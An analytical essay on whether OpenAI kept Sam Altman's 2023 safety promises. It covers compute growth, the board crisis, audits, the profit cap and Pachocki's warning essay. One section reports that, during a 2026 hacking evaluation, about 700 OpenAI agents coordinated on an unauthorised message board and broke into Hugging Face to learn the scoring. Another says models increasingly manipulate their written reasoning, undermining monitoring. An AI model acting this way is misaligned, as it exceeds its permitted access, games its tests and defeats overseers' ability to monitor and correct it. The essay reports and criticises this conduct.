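Altman's $7 trillion no longer looks so extraordinary. Blue Spoon Consulting's *What Hath Sam Wrought?* quotes a journalist's report that Altman told employees OpenAI aimed to build 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033, which would cost more than $10 trillion.

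Alexander's compute argument assumes that computing power grows "slowly and conspicuously", so a company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to gather $1 billion. The growth has been conspicuous but not slow. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, took in about $3.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended a month before Alexander's post. Xinhua (November 2026), *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, puts the latest quarter at about $108 billion, a thirtyfold increase in less than four years. Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, since prices change and newer chips do more for the same money.

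Hardware might still improve slowly compared with an AI that improves its own algorithms. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). It attributed one new model's unusually strong results to more computing power and organisational investment, which roughly fits the compute argument. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Altman has also become less confident that takeoff will be slow. In a February 2026 interview quoted in VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, he said he expected a "faster takeoff than I originally thought".

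### The alarm of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", which is close to what Alexander meant by a fire alarm.

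Companies responded first, with OpenAI adding safeguards, delaying GPT-6.1 and publishing an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Leaders of several companies said they supported slowing down. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

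The legal response was slower. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). After that month's congressional elections, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026). AI was newly prominent in the campaign, but the subjects candidates raised were job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Voters were worried about AI mostly for reasons that had little to do with the break-in.

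This was a much bigger reaction than the one to Bing's threats in 2023, which Alexander says everyone laughed off. But one company delayed a model, one state went to court, and the leading developers kept competing, which fell short of the concerted response that supporters of the fire alarm argument predict. Nobody died in the break-in, so a deadlier incident might still produce the response Alexander described. Supporters would have to hope for an incident that was bad enough to unite governments but still left them time to act.

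Alexander has since become more pessimistic about how much time there would be. Alexander writes in *Introducing plan A* (2026) that the world could go from basically normal to being under the control of a superintelligence within a year or two, and that even a "nimble and competent government" would have trouble responding that quickly. The Metaculus forecasts put superintelligence about three and a half years after the Hugging Face break-in. That is a longer warning than the five months Alexander feared, but almost five months had already passed by early December.

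## Whether OpenAI's promises could be believed

All three arguments for speed depend on AI companies becoming careful later, when they would have to give up the most to do so. Alexander also considers that OpenAI may not intend to become careful.

### The cynical reading

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the mild version of this view, that OpenAI wrote its statement to defuse criticism, as any company out to make money might. Brian Chau's harsher version is that the warnings are a form of self-promotion. When OpenAI calls itself exciting and innovative, everyone recognises the promotion and ignores it, but when it warns that its products might take over the world, it sounds self-critical and people still come away thinking that the products must be extraordinary.

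Alexander isn't sure whether this is too cynical. OpenAI talked about safety long before it had a chatbot to advertise, and according to the headline of an article about its founding in 2015, Elon Musk had started it to make sure AI "doesn't destroy the world". But Alexander has trouble reconciling this with OpenAI's part in the AI race. He says alignment researchers in the early 2010s wanted to leave the field to DeepMind, the first big AI company, so that it could go slowly. OpenAI ended that plan by competing, and in his view it had never given a good explanation for doing so.

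Altman did give Musk an explanation privately, in the same month as the statement. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath 2026) prints their emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that OpenAI had made sure neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". When Musk replied that the fate of civilisation was at stake, Altman agreed. This exchange counts against Chau's theory, since the emails weren't meant for customers, though Altman was also trying to placate Musk, who was known to worry about AI.

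The milder theory holds up better. Musk's lawyers questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a diary entry in which he wondered what would take him "to 1 billion". Brockman testified that the mission came first but the money "definitely mattered". People can believe in a mission and still make the decisions a profit-seeking company would make.

The LessWrong commenter who described Altman's sentences as "cheap words" was still glad he had written them. Writing them took little effort, but once Altman had written that OpenAI would treat the risks as existential, employees and critics could compare its decisions with that sentence.

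### What the FTX comparison can show

Alexander describes a rule he wishes he had followed before FTX collapsed. He imagines that a man named Sam, whom he is inclined to like because Sam has praised his blog, founds a multibillion-dollar company that claims to be saving the world. Everyone there is nice and says the right things, but the company is aggressive and seems to cut ethical corners, and some of Alexander's more perceptive friends have a bad feeling about it. He should then consider that the people there may be lying, or at least that they may be less clever than they think and their plan may spiral out of control before it does any good.

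The description fits both Sam Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman, but two cases don't establish a pattern. Alexander chose the features after FTX had failed, and many aggressive founders with pleasant employees never defraud anyone. FTX also committed its crime in secret, whereas OpenAI was releasing its chatbots publicly. So the comparison isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything.

A good statement should hardly change anyone's mind if sincere and insincere founders are about equally likely to write one. The more useful half of the rule is the possibility that the plan will spiral out of control, because that can happen without anyone lying. Alexander thinks many people at FTX really believed they were acting for the greater good.

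### Altman's email about rivals

On 1 October 2022, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Willison (2026) posted the text of the message in July, giving *Musk v. Altman* as its source.

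Other messages in the case also show OpenAI's leaders considering how to limit competition. Heath quotes Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, complaining in 2022 that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". That October, Altman thought OpenAI was strong enough to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer that year, saw an open release as a way to keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition, but objected to rushing one out in response to a similar release that Stability was about to make.

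Less than five months after the email, Altman's statement listed open-sourcing models as a way to promote the use of AI, and said that wide access would decentralise power. Both motives may have been real, since a free model helps its users and hurts competitors, but the public heard only about the benefits of wide access. The plan was likely to slow start-ups looking for their first investors rather than Google, which weakens the defence that fewer competitors would mean less of a race. OpenAI did not release an open language model of this kind until August 2025, so the email is better evidence of what Altman wanted than of any harm he did.

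### A trigger fixed in advance

Alexander still advises thanking OpenAI and holding it to its word, because it had volunteered "to destroy the world a bit less" and some of its promises looked like commitments that public opinion, or possibly the courts, could enforce. But other companies could learn that promises alone earn praise, so thanking OpenAI makes sense only if people also hold it to its word.

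Alexander's test of a firm commitment is whether the company has said beforehand exactly what will trigger it and what it will then do. ExxonMobil could pass by making a legally binding promise to change its behaviour when warming reaches 1.5 degrees. Anyone can check the temperature, and the company can't redefine the threshold when it arrives. Altman's four main promises do much less well:

| Promise in the statement | Trigger | Who decides |
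|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Typically, a better-than-even chance of success within two years | Not specified |
| Submit to independent audits | The release of a new system | Not specified |
| Cap investors' returns and let the nonprofit override commercial interests | A contractual limit for the cap; for the override, a need such as safety | The nonprofit's board, for the override |
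| Change deployment plans | Harms begin to outweigh benefits "at some point" | Not specified |

The stop-and-assist clause comes closest to passing because it gives specific odds. Alexander asks who decides whether a project has reached those odds, what counts as AGI, and which projects are "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI's Charter partly answers the second question by defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify who judges whether a system qualifies. It doesn't settle the other two questions either, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". In June 2026 the clause still had the wording Alexander quoted, with no firmer trigger.

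That month, Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so the details of the clause now mattered. If OpenAI is that close, a competitor with equally good models might well have an even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI could answer that it was still ahead, that the competitor was not careful enough, or that automated research is not AGI, and it would decide each of these questions itself. The clause also seems to assume a single front-runner. If OpenAI stopped to help one of two leading competitors, those two would still be racing each other.

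### Audits

OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4 before Altman called for independent audits in his statement. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks had access to early versions. One tester, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the Financial Times (2023) that she had not expected such a detailed guide to attacking military systems from the model. She and other security testers found its answers considerably safer by the end of testing.

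ARC Evals, the group Alexander thought Altman had in mind, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. This outside testing was useful, but ARC Evals did not have the final version, which an auditor would normally examine, and OpenAI decided what to do with the results.

Testing could also be rushed. An OpenAI representative told the Washington Post (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that the safety team knew time would be tight before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, so it did "dry runs" to be ready when the model arrived. The representative said that executives fully supported the team and had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. The fallback was sensible, but OpenAI ran the tests itself.

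OpenAI came much closer to its promise in November 2026, when it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Outsiders who work at the company can learn far more than testers who get a model for a few weeks. But an assessor can miss a danger outside its scope, and the public may hear about a problem only after the release. Altman had promised to say more about audits in 2023, so this arrangement came three years late.

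### The profit cap and the board

The profit cap was weaker than it sounded. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, Microsoft's return on its first investment of $1 billion was capped at twenty times that amount. Microsoft's chief financial officer remarked that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". A 2023 agreement capped the return on a new $10 billion investment at $60 billion, but that cap rose by 20% a year, which would double it in about four years. The nonprofit would get 2% of profits until investors had received their full returns. These figures come from OpenAI's opponents in court, but if they are right, the cap would have constrained OpenAI only after enormous success.

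The nonprofit used its power in November 2023, when its board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had reviewed drafts of the statement. In testimony that Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that the board acted partly because Altman had failed to tell it about ChatGPT before the release and had been slow to add a safety expert. One candidate was Paul Christiano, who had also reviewed the statement. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a more commercial background.

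McCauley also cited false assurances about safety reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, drawing on Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, recounts that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury...*, reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board. However, a law firm that reviewed the firing for the new board concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it.

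Altman was back within five days. Most employees had demanded his return, and Microsoft was discussing hiring him along with much of the staff. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". The board had the legal power to override the commercial side but could not use it without risking the whole company. Most of the directors who had tried to check Altman lost their seats, but Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, reported that neither Microsoft nor the other investors would get seats on the enlarged board.

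Toner and McCauley later argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported. At the same time, former employees were objecting to exit agreements that put their shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares so that the agreement would not bind him. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, but he also said the terms were his fault and that he was embarrassed. Such agreements matter because outsiders often depend on former employees to learn whether a company has kept its promises.

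In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the promised cap on investors' returns and turned its commercial side into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors. The promise of nonprofit control therefore remains in a new form, but that arrangement has not been tested in a crisis.

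Alexander had thought that courts might enforce some of the promises in the statement, and Musk's lawsuit could have shown whether they would enforce OpenAI's early ones. In January 2026 the judge refused to throw out the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, though she called the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The case ended in May without resolving the question, because an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

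### Changing course

Altman's promise to change OpenAI's deployment plans is the vaguest of the four. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is closer to what Alexander wanted. It sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. But in 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is when a company in a race would most want to loosen those requirements.

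OpenAI's chief scientist came close to saying that it was time for a change. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Much of his worry is about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and he says this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

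Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But he says the company is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly develops its own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He says that greatly accelerating research is not the right thing for researchers to do collectively. His strongest argument for continuing quickly is that the world needs powerful, aligned AI to defend it against other AI.

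This position is coherent for someone who believes one company can't stop a race, but it means OpenAI keeps doing what he warns against until others agree to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the warning in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary named after the essay. He paraphrased Pachocki as saying that researchers have so far mostly steered progress towards self-improvement rather than away from it.

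OpenAI's behaviour that summer was also mixed. It paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Fortune reported that in mid-August its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Pachocki's essay appeared three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. On the same day OpenAI announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, a figure given in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

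Three weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 at some commercial cost, which is the best evidence that Pachocki meant what he wrote. But OpenAI had released a successor by November, and it has not made the significant change to continuous deployment that Altman promised if the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment shifted. OpenAI could say that the balance hasn't shifted yet, and nobody can show otherwise because Altman never said how to tell.

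### The Bing guess and Alexander's reminder

Alexander's most hopeful guess was that OpenAI had given Microsoft a rough draft of GPT-4 for Bing, that Microsoft had skipped fine-tuning and other precautions, and that the resulting embarrassment had made OpenAI listen to safety researchers, who helped bring about the statement.

Later reporting supports the first part. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing without further training, and Microsoft went ahead. Fortune (2023) found that users in India had encountered disturbing behaviour from the chatbot months before the public launch. Accounts differ on how much safety training the model had received, so Alexander may have exaggerated when he wrote that Microsoft skipped it.

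But he was probably too generous to OpenAI. Microsoft ran the Indian test without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, as Windows Central explains, but Altman then failed to tell his own directors about it. Together with Murati's testimony, this makes it harder to believe that OpenAI could be relied on to take the precautions Microsoft had skipped. The timing also casts doubt on the idea that Bing changed OpenAI's mind. The New York Times put the chatbot's strangest conversation on its front page only about a week before Altman published his statement, which ten named reviewers had already read in draft.

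Alexander's post on Altman's $7 trillion chip plan, published about two weeks before his reminder for 1 March 2024, comes closest to answering it. His view there was that OpenAI put scaling before safety, which is closer to the cynical reading than to his hope that the company would become a "safety model". In 2025 he published an explainer on OpenAI's plan to buy out its nonprofit, and he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain races towards superintelligence. The scenario's lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and risked his shares so that he could speak freely.
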